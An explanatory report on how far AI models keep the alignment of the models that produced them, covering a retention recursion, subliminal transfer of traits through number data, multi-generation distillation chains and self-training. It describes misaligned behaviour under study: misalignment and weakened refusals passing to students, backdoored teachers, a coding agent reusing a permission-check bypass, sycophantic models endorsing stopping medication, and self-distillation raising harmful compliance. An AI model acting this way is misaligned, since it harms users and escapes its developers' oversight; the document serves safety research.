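# Estimating how much alignment each AI generation retains, from distillation chains and model version histories

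## What does it mean for one generation of AI to retain the alignment of the last?

Alignment retention is the extent to which a new AI system keeps the alignment of the system that helped produce it. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend. For example, an aligned system refuses requests it should refuse and tells users the truth even when flattery would please them more. A generation is one step in which an existing model helps produce a new one, through its outputs, judgements or work. A sequence of such models is called a lineage.

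Models already do a good deal of that work. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

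Small changes in alignment compound over generations. If a lineage loses 2% of a good trait at each generation and nothing replaces the loss, about two thirds of the trait remains after twenty generations. If it removes a tenth of its remaining error at each generation, about an eighth of the error remains after the same period. Anthropic describes both prospects for AI systems that build their successors. The rare misalignment of present models could compound until people lose control, or the models could be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not. Anthropic counts this among the things it is least certain about. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds formal results on goal preservation for idealised agents and experiments over limited sequences of updates, but treats longer sequences as an open question.

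### What passes from parent to successor

In a distillation chain, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher, then use the student as the teacher of a third model, and so on. Each student starts from its own base model and receives only data from its teacher, not the teacher's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how safety properties change over repeated updates, cites experiments in which traits passed through generated data whose visible content did not express them. Reading the data is therefore a poor way to find out what a student will inherit, so researchers have to test the student.

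In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs or those of its direct predecessor instead of from a separate teacher. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, for example, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) train an initial model on a small set of examples that show some trait, such as sycophancy. They then have the resulting model answer a set of prompts, train the next model on those answers, and repeat. In restarted training, every cycle starts from the initial model, so only the synthetic dataset passes from one cycle to the next. In continued training, each cycle starts from its predecessor's weights, which can carry tendencies that the sampled answers happen not to show.

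Judgements can also pass from one generation to the next. Many developers use preference training, which teaches a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, and earlier models may write or rank the candidate answers. Someone also has to choose which outputs the next model learns from. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, in *The Alignment Game*, study this curation mathematically and argue that when models are trained on their own outputs, alignment with users' preferences becomes a recursive process instead of a one-time one.

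A large laboratory's successive public releases form the least tidy kind of lineage, because a new release may draw on its predecessor's text, rankings, code and experiments as well as on material that no model produced. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, notes that new training pipelines inherit conventions and tools from old ones. It estimates that a major release comes about every six months and replaces roughly half of the parts of the pipeline that shape a model's behaviour. Companies also keep their behaviour specifications, the documents that set out how a model should act. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* explains that these are hard to rewrite because a specification reflects an agreement among legal and technical staff, leadership and others, and a large change means getting that agreement again.

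Flaws can also reach a later model through an agent's working habits. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it, so the mistake goes no further. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs learns the shortcut.

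Similarity between AI generations is weak evidence of inheritance. Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in several descendants do not by themselves establish transmission, because the descendants may share another cause. Two successive releases might both flatter users because the same company trained both to please similar customers. A useful model of succession has to distinguish between what an AI inherits from its parent and what the developer adds anew.

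### A simple recursion

A succession model is an equation that gives a new model's alignment error from that of the model that produced it. The simplest one starts from a single alignment trait that the developer wants. Let s(n) be the strength of the trait in generation n, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully as intended). Of the parent's strength a share r survives into the successor, and the developer instils a further amount u:

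s(n+1) = r·s(n) + u

If a parent's trait has strength 0.9, with r = 0.9 and u = 0.08, the successor inherits 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The developer's own training adds 0.08, so the trait's strength in the successor is 0.89.

The alignment error e is what is missing, e = 1 − s. Putting 1 − e in place of s on both sides gives

1 − e(n+1) = r·(1 − e(n)) + u

and, after rearranging,

e(n+1) = r·e(n) + b, where b = 1 − r − u.

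The fresh error, b, is the error a successor would have even if its parent had none. It is the part of the trait that the successor does not inherit and the developer does not restore. Since b cannot be negative on this scale, r + u cannot exceed 1.

When r is below 1, the lineage has a fixed point, a level of error at which it stops changing. Setting e(n+1) equal to e(n) and solving gives e* = b/(1 − r). The distance to that level shrinks by the factor r at every generation, so after n generations

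e(n) = e* + rⁿ·(e(0) − e*).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.08, the fresh error is b = 1 − 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.02 and the fixed point is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Every lineage with these values of r and u moves towards an error of 0.2, so it gets worse if it starts below 0.2 and better if it starts above. In one generation, a starting error of 0.1 rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.11, while a starting error of 0.5 falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.47. After ten generations, the two errors are about 0.165 and 0.305.

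The example also shows that r differs from the step ratio, the easiest figure to compute, which is a trait's measured strength in one generation divided by its strength in the generation before. The error's step ratio is 0.11/0.1 = 1.1 in the first lineage and 0.47/0.5 = 0.94 in the second. An observer who took these for retention coefficients would conclude that the first lineage amplifies its error and the second corrects it, though r is 0.9 in both. We can recover r by comparing the lineages. The parents differed by 0.4 and the successors differ by 0.36, and 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. This works because subtracting one lineage's equation from the other's cancels b. Other things equal, r is therefore the share of a difference between two parents that remains between their successors.

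A trait that holds steady over many generations has a step ratio of 1, but that ratio doesn't determine r either. If nothing passes from parent to successor and the developer instils 0.8 of the trait from scratch each time, the error is 0.2 in every generation. A lineage with r = 0.9 and u = 0.08 that has reached its fixed point has the same error. The two lineages would differ only if something went wrong with one of the parents.

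### Why high retention is not good in itself

The coefficient r measures how much a model inherits of whatever sets its parent apart, good or bad. The table compares lineages with the same fixed point, 0.2, but different retention.

| r | u | b | Error after ten generations, starting at 0.1 | Error after ten generations, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
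| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.165 | 0.305 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.471 |

If r is 0.5, the first model's alignment stops mattering well before the tenth generation. If r is 0.99, it still has nearly all of its original effect at the tenth generation, whether that effect is good or bad.

Whether a rise in r is good also depends on what stays fixed. If the developer's contribution stays at u = 0.08, raising r from 0.9 to 0.92 reduces the fresh error to zero, and therefore the fixed point too. If the fresh error stays at b = 0.02, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fixed point from 0.2 to 0.4, because each generation's new mistakes persist for longer. So knowing that models retain 95% of something is not enough to tell whether that is good or bad.

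The developer's contribution may not last either. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* compares alignment to a pot that stays warm only while a burner runs. Developers keep a system aligned by applying selection pressure, but that pressure may be finite, because selecting too hard against one set of measures can teach models to evade them. In the recursion, this would appear as a falling u. If u dropped to zero in the lineage with r = 0.9, the fixed point would move from 0.2 to 1, and less than half of the trait's strength would remain after seven generations.

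The recursion is highly simplified. It has one dimension, whereas a real model can become more honest and more careless with permissions in the same release. It is linear, so a parent passes on the same share of its trait however strong the trait is. Its parameters are constant, although training methods change from year to year and a developer who notices a bad parent will probably work harder on the successor. More elaborate models relax only some of these assumptions. EleutherAI's model, which tracks competing pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, also holds several of its central rates constant, an acknowledged limitation.

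### The idea of a basin of attraction

In the recursion, only the developer's work, u, offsets the alignment lost in inheritance. A more hopeful possibility is that the parent does some of the repair. This idea goes back to *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes and stay in control.

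The argument starts from an incorrigible agent, which will generally want successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists, or grows if later agents also copy imperfectly. In the recursion, perfect copying means r = 1 and u = 0, so the error stays constant. Imperfect copying means r is slightly below 1 and u is still 0. Over enough generations, the error then approaches its fixed point of 1, where none of the original alignment is left, whatever the exact value of r.

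Christiano argues that a corrigible agent wants successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own preferences differ. A rough idea of those preferences is enough for the agent to know that the overseer would want that idea to become more accurate. A whole neighbourhood of imperfect starting points, called the basin of attraction, would therefore lead towards the same acceptable result. Christiano pictures these systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on the balance beam others had imagined, where any slip is fatal. In the recursion, such a lineage has r below 1 and b close to 0.

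The linear recursion cannot represent the edge of a basin, however, because with r below 1 every lineage converges to the same fixed point, no matter how bad its start. An edge requires retention that varies with the error. Suppose that parents with an error below 0.3 produce successors with 10% less error, and parents above 0.3 produce successors with 10% more. Parents at 0.28 and 0.32 then have successors at about 0.25 and 0.35. The difference between them has grown from 0.04 to 0.10, so an experimenter comparing these two lineages would find a retention coefficient of 2.5, while two lineages well inside the basin would give 0.9.

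Christiano calls his account "not at all formal" and acknowledges that some small perturbations would push a system away from corrigibility, and that learned corrigibility is subject to the usual robustness failures. He also excludes agents that are corrigible only as a means to goals they share with the overseer, since a slight divergence in values would make them the overseer's adversaries.

Later critics have challenged the repair mechanism. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that testing and fixing will quickly remove the faults developers can detect, then stall with the main faults still in place. The essay compares this to building a cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. Leaks and drag show up at once, but the lake can't reproduce a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builder needs a theory of how conditions at sea will differ. On this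 view, a cooperative AI would not help much, because it too would be guessing about conditions that neither it nor its developers had met. If that is right, a lineage's measured error can fall towards zero while its actual error levels off somewhere higher. The argument relies on reasoning about hypothetical designs, which the essay admits can overestimate the risk.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) informally tested which way current models would shift alignment by letting them edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more diligently from harm. Christiano's argument depends on changes in this direction. But the models only revised a text, and estimating r would require training successors on the revised texts and measuring their behavior.

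## How much of a trait survives a chain of distilled models?

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through data that has no visible connection to the trait. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher with a preference for owls develops that preference too. Researchers can use this effect to measure retention unusually cleanly. If every student starts from the same base model and trains only on numbers, any preference for owls beyond the base model's must have come from the student's teacher.

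Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They turned a copy of a base model into a teacher, either by prompting it to love owls or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset). The teacher then continued number sequences such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter removed every answer that departed from a strict format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining sequences and asked it about its favourite animal.

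GPT-4.1 students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. Neither researchers reading the data nor language models prompted to look for hidden traits could reliably find any.

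Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The theorem gives the direction of the movement but not its size, so it does not determine r. The effect is weak or absent when the two models have different base models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can transmit a liking for cats. A prompt to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, in a roughly constant direction. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers can imitate them better by acquiring the same shift, which brings the liking for cats with it. When the researchers cancelled the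 shift in the teacher but kept the prompt, its numbers transmitted almost none of the liking.

### How much passes in one step

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect for a trait closer to safety, the refusal of harmful requests. They shifted a teacher's activations to weaken its refusals, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts with the shift applied, and trained a student on the answers. They trained a control student on answers from the same teacher without the shift. They gave the teachers and students 100 harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers.

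Their transfer ratio divides the difference between the treated and control students by the difference between the treated and control teachers. It compares two parents and their successors, so it is the retention coefficient r for one step. The table gives the shares of unsafe answers for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. It omits the weakest shift, which barely changed the teachers.

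| Strength of the shift | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | r | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

In both models, r rises with the damage to the teacher. The rise is smooth in Qwen2.5 but has a sharp threshold in Llama-2, whose students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing. The rates are rough because they come from 100 requests, and the 95% interval for the most damaged Qwen2.5 student runs from about 50% to 69%. At the strongest shift, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled, so the last Llama-2 row is less reliable.

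The damage would fade quickly if each student taught the next just as a shifted teacher with the same rate of unsafe answers does. Interpolation between the table's figures suggests that a Qwen2.5 chain would fall from 92% to 60%, 26%, 13% and then 9%, which is not far above the control. A Llama-2 chain would fall from 97% to 33% and then to about 3%.

Retention also depends on the trait. The preferences for owls and trees in the *Nature* paper are simple, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds that a skill can pass the same way. Students counted letters with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for the unprompted model and 29.8% with the best instructions the researchers tried. Narrower habits are harder to transmit. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The teachers followed the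 rule almost perfectly, but students trained on their sampled sequences inherited little of it. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information, could inherit substantially more. By contrast, behaviour associated with benchmark tests passed even through number sequences.

### A chain of ten generations

These experiments all stop after one step. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says persistence over several rounds of distillation is worth investigating, and König and colleagues ask whether small effects might accumulate. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the chain for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

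The researchers tested the owl preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher, generation 0, is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on 90 question-answer pairs in which every answer names owls. It then receives 30,000 prompts, each with three to six random numbers and a request for eight more. A filter keeps only answers containing nothing but digits, spaces and punctuation. Generation 1 is a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned on those answers. It performs the same number task to produce the data for generation 2, and so on. This is restarted training, so only the numbers link one generation to the next. The researchers ran three such lineages from different random seeds.

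The first of two measures of the trait is a keyword screen. Each model answers 20 questions three times each. Every question asks it to choose an animal, and the screen counts the answers that mention an owl. A human annotator who did not know the screen's results classified all 340 checked answers the same way.

The second is an activation probe, which measures changes in the model's internal activations. On a separate set of prompts, the researchers subtracted the base model's average activations from a teacher's to find the direction in which the owl training had moved that teacher. They then measured how far each student had moved from the base in that direction, as a fraction of its own teacher's movement. For each lineage, they used the direction from the other two lineages' teachers, so that no lineage helped define the measure applied to it.

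| Measure | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Mean step ratio, generations 1 to 5 | Mean step ratio, generations 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword screen | 1.00 | 0.556 | 0.211 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activation probe | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The probe figures are for layer 24 of the model's 28 layers. At generation ten, layer 16 gave almost the same result (0.580) and layer 8 gave a lower one (0.472).

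The trait survived ten rounds of training only on numbers. At generation ten, the three lineages mentioned owls in 12, 11 and 15 of 60 answers, while the base model mentioned them in none of 300. The individual rates are uncertain because they come from so few questions. The 95% interval for the first lineage runs from 0.067 to 0.350, but all three intervals exclude zero.

Vo and colleagues ran another control that matters more for the recursion, a lineage whose first parent was an untouched copy of the base model, with everything else the same. In the equation s(n+1) = r·s(n) + u, which works for any trait, wanted or not, such a parent has s = 0, so its successor shows u alone. The probe readings of this lineage differed from zero by less than 1% of a teacher's reading. Training on numbers from a parent with no liking for owls therefore adds practically none, at least over the two generations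 tested. With u near zero, the step ratio is approximately r, so it is a reasonable estimate of retention in this chain, though not in general.

### Why the first step differs from the rest

Extrapolating from the first generation alone would have badly underestimated how much of the trait survived the chain. The first step left 0.556 of the expression. If every step had retained that same fraction, about 0.003 would have remained after ten generations. The measured rate at generation ten was some 75 times higher.

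The kind of training data changes only at the first step. The teacher learned about owls from text, but its student had to learn from numbers, which may transmit only part of what the text had taught. Whatever reached generation 1 had already passed through numbers once, so a larger share of it would plausibly survive the next pass. The probe also exaggerates the first loss somewhat. Its direction comes from the teachers, so a teacher scores near the maximum by construction and a student is almost certain to score lower.

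The filter made the first step unpredictable as well. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the filter removed between 3.5% and 39% of the number data from six teachers, and 97.7% and 98.5% from the other two. The most heavily filtered teacher had mostly answered the number prompts with text, which left 444 usable sequences out of 30,000. Its first student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about as often as the base model did on the same questions.

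To test whether the small amount of data was the cause, the researchers cut a successful teacher's data down to 444 sequences too. Its students' owl mentions fell from 37% to 4%. (These figures come from an older set of questions, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.) The choice of teacher also mattered. With 4,467 sequences from the successful teacher, students mentioned owls in 15% of answers. The same number of sequences from a teacher fine-tuned with more adjustable weights produced one mention in 60 answers. That teacher had talked about owls in most of its number answers, and the filter had removed those.

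All this limits what 0.556 can represent. Vo and colleagues fixed the first of their three seeds in advance but chose the other two because the filter had left them plenty of data. If the other three lightly filtered teachers had done as well as these, and the two heavily filtered ones had passed on none of the trait, the average over all eight would have been about 0.42. Testing the teachers' liking for owls could not have shown which lineages would fail, since all eight had a perfect score.

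### Traits that a model has but does not show

The keyword screen and the probe give different estimates of how much of the trait is left, and the gap grows much larger when the prompt changes. Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt, a short text before the conversation that tells the model what it is, and every generation was trained with it. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, while their teachers still mentioned them in 75% to 87% of answers. The probe reading stayed positive for every question in all three lineages, at about 30% of its level under the default prompt.

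With the empty prompt, generation 1 already mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, so the lack of owl answers did not develop gradually over the chain. Vo and colleagues' simplest explanation is that the students learned the preference as tied to the default prompt. An auditor who tested the students without that prompt would measure almost no retention from generation 1 onwards.

A positive probe reading doesn't prove that a preference for owls remains. The lineage with only 444 sequences failed to transmit the preference, yet its readings under the default prompt were still positive, at 15% to 18% of its teacher's. The researchers also got positive readings from the successful students when they applied a decoy direction built from two sets of prompts about dolphins.

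A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took the difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the base model's, and added it to the base model's activations as it wrote. With the empty prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, averaged over the three lineages, although the students had mentioned none. Differences from the untouched and the failed lineages produced no mentions of owls. The added shift was nearly as large as the layer's normal activations, so the experiment shows that the students' internal change can produce the behaviour, but not that it would do so at its natural strength.

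Blank and colleagues found a similar gap after a single step. Their students learned the teacher's internal direction every time, even when it was random. The students' behaviour changed only when that direction could also change the untreated model's behaviour. Across 16 animals, the strength of that effect on the untreated model predicted well which preferences a student would pick up, and preferences for four animals with no effect did not transfer.

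The gap between a trait's internal strength and its effect on behaviour varies. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes an experiment with small, 410-million-parameter Pythia models in which the two corresponded fairly well. The post recommends drawing a calibration curve before any transfer experiment, by shifting a model's activations by known amounts and recording how its behaviour changes.

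Vo and colleagues' averages give a rough version of such a curve. Based on their step ratios, generation 5 would score about 0.62 on the probe and 0.30 on the screen. Generations 1, 5 and 10 then lie almost on a straight line, with expression falling by about 0.02 for each 0.01 lost on the probe. If the line continued, owl mentions would reach zero with the probe still at about 0.47. Three points from selected lineages cannot establish such a threshold, but one value of r cannot describe both measures, because the students lost 62% of their expression and only 23% of their internal displacement between generations 1 and 10. It is not known whether a parent that no longer mentions owls would still transmit the preference. Vo and colleagues propose to test this by continuing a chain past that point.

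### Slow decay or a floor?

On both measures, the trait declined more slowly as the chain went on. It could be approaching a floor, a level at which it would stay, or it could still be falling toward zero at an ever slower rate. The difference matters a lot for an unwanted trait, because a floor would leave every later generation with it.

The recursion offers one explanation. Dividing s(n+1) = r·s(n) + u by s(n) gives the step ratio:

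s(n+1)/s(n) = r + u/s(n)

If u is positive, the second term grows as the trait weakens, so the step ratio rises even though r stays constant. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.02, the ratio is 0.94 when the trait is 0.5 and 0.98 when it is 0.25. The ratio reaches 1 at the fixed point, where the trait is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

A recursion of this kind with r = 0.755 and u = 0.137 closely matches the probe readings for generations 1, 5 and 10 and levels off at 0.56. Vo and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the reading at generation k is proportional to k to the power −0.11. Using only the first seven generations, they predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for generations 8, 9 and 10. The measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. The recursion gives 0.586, 0.580 and 0.575, but the power law's match is stronger evidence because it was a forecast.

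A third possibility is that the later step ratio of 0.985 simply continues. The three curves agree at generation ten and then separate.

| Probe reading at generation | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step ratio of 0.985 | 0.575 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Power law | 0.575 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Recursion with a floor | 0.575 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The constant ratio would halve the reading every 46 generations. The power law also approaches zero, but it would take more than 5,000 generations to halve the reading from generation ten, so in practice the reading levels off. The forecasts are also sensitive to small errors. A constant ratio of 0.99 instead of 0.985 would leave a reading of 0.23 at generation 100 instead of 0.15.

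The keyword screen is no more decisive. Vo and colleagues fitted its rates with two exponential curves, one that falls by 9% at each step towards zero and one that levels off at 0.23. The second fits somewhat better by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. But its floor is above the 0.211 already measured at generation ten, and the researchers treat the floor only as a hypothesis. At generation 20, the first curve would give about 16 owl mentions in 180 answers and the second about 42, a difference larger than the likely sampling error.

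The control with the untouched parent counts against the recursion's explanation of the probe readings. For the trait to level off at 0.56, u would have to be about 0.137 of the teacher's strength at every generation, but in the control it was below 0.01. If nothing outside the parent replenishes the trait, it can level off only if some part of it passes on undiminished. In that case, the rising step ratio must come from r itself.

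One reason r might rise is that the trait is a mixture of parts that fade at different speeds. Suppose half of it has a retention of 0.8 per step and the other half 0.99. The step ratio for the whole trait starts at 0.895 and reaches 0.97 by the eleventh step, because the fragile half is nearly gone and most of what remains is the durable half. The curve flattens even though each part's retention stays constant and nothing is added.

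Averaging many exponential curves that decay at different rates can produce something that looks like a power law, a problem well known in research on human memory. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* measured how people's sense of being tilted faded in a centrifuge. When fitted to each person's data separately, a power law had on average a 31% larger error than an exponential curve with a floor term. In a single fit to all 921 measurements, the two curves had almost the same error.

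The owl chains contain some evidence of such a mixture. Of the 20 questions, 15 to 18 produced at least one mention of owls in generation 1. By generation 10, only 6 to 9 did, and three questions accounted for about half or more of all mentions. Among the questions that still produced owls, mentions fell more slowly than if the preference had faded evenly. Vo and colleagues treat this as only a hint because each question had just three answers.

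The memory study also lists criteria for data that can tell such curves apart, including at least nine points in time and a high ratio of the largest amount retained to the smallest. Ten generations meet the first criterion, but the probe falls well short of the second, since its reading at generation 1 was only 1.3 times its reading at generation 10.

Longer chains would help, and a shorter experiment might too. If retention rises because weak preferences survive better than strong ones, a teacher given a weak liking for owls from the start should pass on nearly all of it. König and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because less damaged teachers passed on a smaller share, though that study tested refusals and used ordinary text. If retention rises because the fragile parts of the preference have already been lost, a new weak teacher should lose a large share at its first step, while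 a student from late in the chain with an equally weak preference should lose very little.

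## When does training on its own outputs weaken a model's traits, and when does it strengthen them?

Self-training usually preserves or weakens a model's traits. It reliably strengthens them under narrower conditions, when each round starts from the previous round's weights and something in the training keeps pushing the model in one direction. Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other on this, but they used different procedures and measured different parameters.

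### Seven traits and three training methods

Roe and colleagues trained a seed model to show one of seven traits, then ran repeated cycles of self-training starting from it. The traits were sycophancy, misalignment (trained in through risky financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about NVIDIA shares.

The researchers compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which in this study responded to everyday requests for advice. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns to imitate free-form documents. This is a small-scale version of pretraining on web text written by earlier models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

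A language model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and, separately, for coherence. Each trait had only 12 test questions. A run counted as amplification if any cycle from the fourth onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model, a margin meant to exceed the noise in the scoring. This definition is generous because one such cycle was enough, but a run whose seed model scored above 85 could not meet it.

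Most traits held steady or decayed under the first two methods when every cycle restarted from the initial model. Only 12 of 270 trials with synthetic documents amplified a trait (five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment). In supervised fine-tuning, bliss stayed roughly constant when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 sampled answers, and it lasted at least 20 cycles with enough seed examples. If training on the outputs of a parent without the trait would have added none of it, as in the owl chain, r must have been very close to 1, because even an r of 0.98 would have removed a third of the trait over 20 cycles.

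The rare amplifications were fragile. With 24 seed examples and 40 sampled answers per cycle, the lucky score rose to nearly the maximum, but with 26 seed examples it fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues then repeated the supervised runs that had amplified a trait, with the same settings but different random choices. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the seed model, but in only one of 170 that also retrained it.

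The second figure partly reflects how hard the seed models were to reproduce. The seed model's hopelessness score was about 5 with 14 seed examples, about 40 with 16, and above 80 with 18. A retrained seed model therefore often lacked the trait, which left nothing to amplify.

The first figure shows that the recursion is incomplete. Lineages from identical parents diverged, which r cannot explain because it multiplies the difference between parents, and that difference was zero. The divergence came from chance, including which few dozen answers the researchers sampled. With datasets this small, the recursion needs a random term, and an r estimated from one pair of lineages could be mostly noise.

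Amplification usually made models less coherent. The luckiest model answered mostly in strings of emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues describe this incoherence as a natural deterrent, since a visibly broken model is unlikely to spread its trait further. Models with amplified sycophancy are a worrying exception. They stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

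### Why preference training amplifies

In the DPO experiments, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, the lucky and bliss scores kept rising, sometimes to extreme levels. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, trait scores rose in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped rising after the second cycle.

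A simple model shows why restarting matters so much. Let d be the difference in trait strength between the latest model and the initial one. The preference pairs display this difference, so suppose that a round of training on them moves a model by g·d. A restarted model begins at zero and a continued model begins at d:

restarted: d(n+1) = g·d(n)

continued: d(n+1) = d(n) + g·d(n) = (1 + g)·d(n)

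With g = 0.3, the same kind of data and the same training objective give r = 0.3 in the restarted lineage and r = 1.3 in the continued one. After five cycles, the restarted lineage has lost nearly all of the trait, while the continued one has almost four times as much as it started with, unless it reaches the end of the scale first.

Continuing from the last weights is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it, and found no amplification. In supervised fine-tuning for hopelessness, the trait amplified in 16 of 30 repeats for continued lineages and 20 of 30 for restarted ones. This is expected, because a model trained on a fair sample of its own outputs already gives those outputs the right probabilities, so the average push from training is zero. DPO adds a direction because it also pushes the model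 away from the rejected answers. The traits still amplified when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, which differed much less from the latest one.

### Misalignment from harmless cues

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much more alarming result. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given extra text, such as feedback or an instruction. Training moves the student's predictions for each next word towards the teacher's. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

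The researchers trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which the initial models had refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless cue, either praise or a remark unrelated to the request. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 other unsafe requests. In the 14-billion-parameter versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3, the praise cue raised compliance from 26% to 94% and from 31% to 97%, respectively. When the student, rather than the teacher, wrote the training answers, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%.

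When a control cue told the model not to help with the request, compliance fell or stayed about the same, so whether the training procedure causes misalignment depends on what the teacher sees. Compliance can rise even when the cue doesn't encourage it. In one experiment, a simulated user praised each answer, even refusals, and compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In another, the user only stated a preference for clear explanations before the model answered, and compliance rose to as much as 64%. Training only on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the effect, but a targeted search found harmless requests that did.

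Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported figures from close to the worst point of each run. They discarded any version of a model that gave unusable text in more than 5% of answers, then picked the remaining version that scored worst for safety on a separate set of questions. Models trained for long enough broke down, much as Roe and colleagues' did, but before that they gave fluent harmful answers. Their scores on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

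The effect grew with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer, while the largest became 64 percentage points more compliant. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, which widens the gap between teacher and student. They tested this on only one model family and with one cue, but a safety margin measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

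The most informative experiment froze the teacher. When the initial model with its cue remained the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the initial teacher's safe answers slightly lowered it. To see why a moving teacher matters, let x be some internal quantity that the cue shifts by δ, and suppose each update closes a share g of the gap between student and teacher:

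frozen teacher: x(n+1) = x(n) + g·(x(0) + δ − x(n))

moving teacher: x(n+1) = x(n) + g·δ

With the frozen teacher, x levels off at x(0) + δ, but with the moving teacher the target is always δ ahead of x, so x keeps moving. If each update closes 5% of the gap to the target (g = 0.05), 100 updates move the student by 0.99δ with the frozen teacher and by 5δ with the moving teacher.

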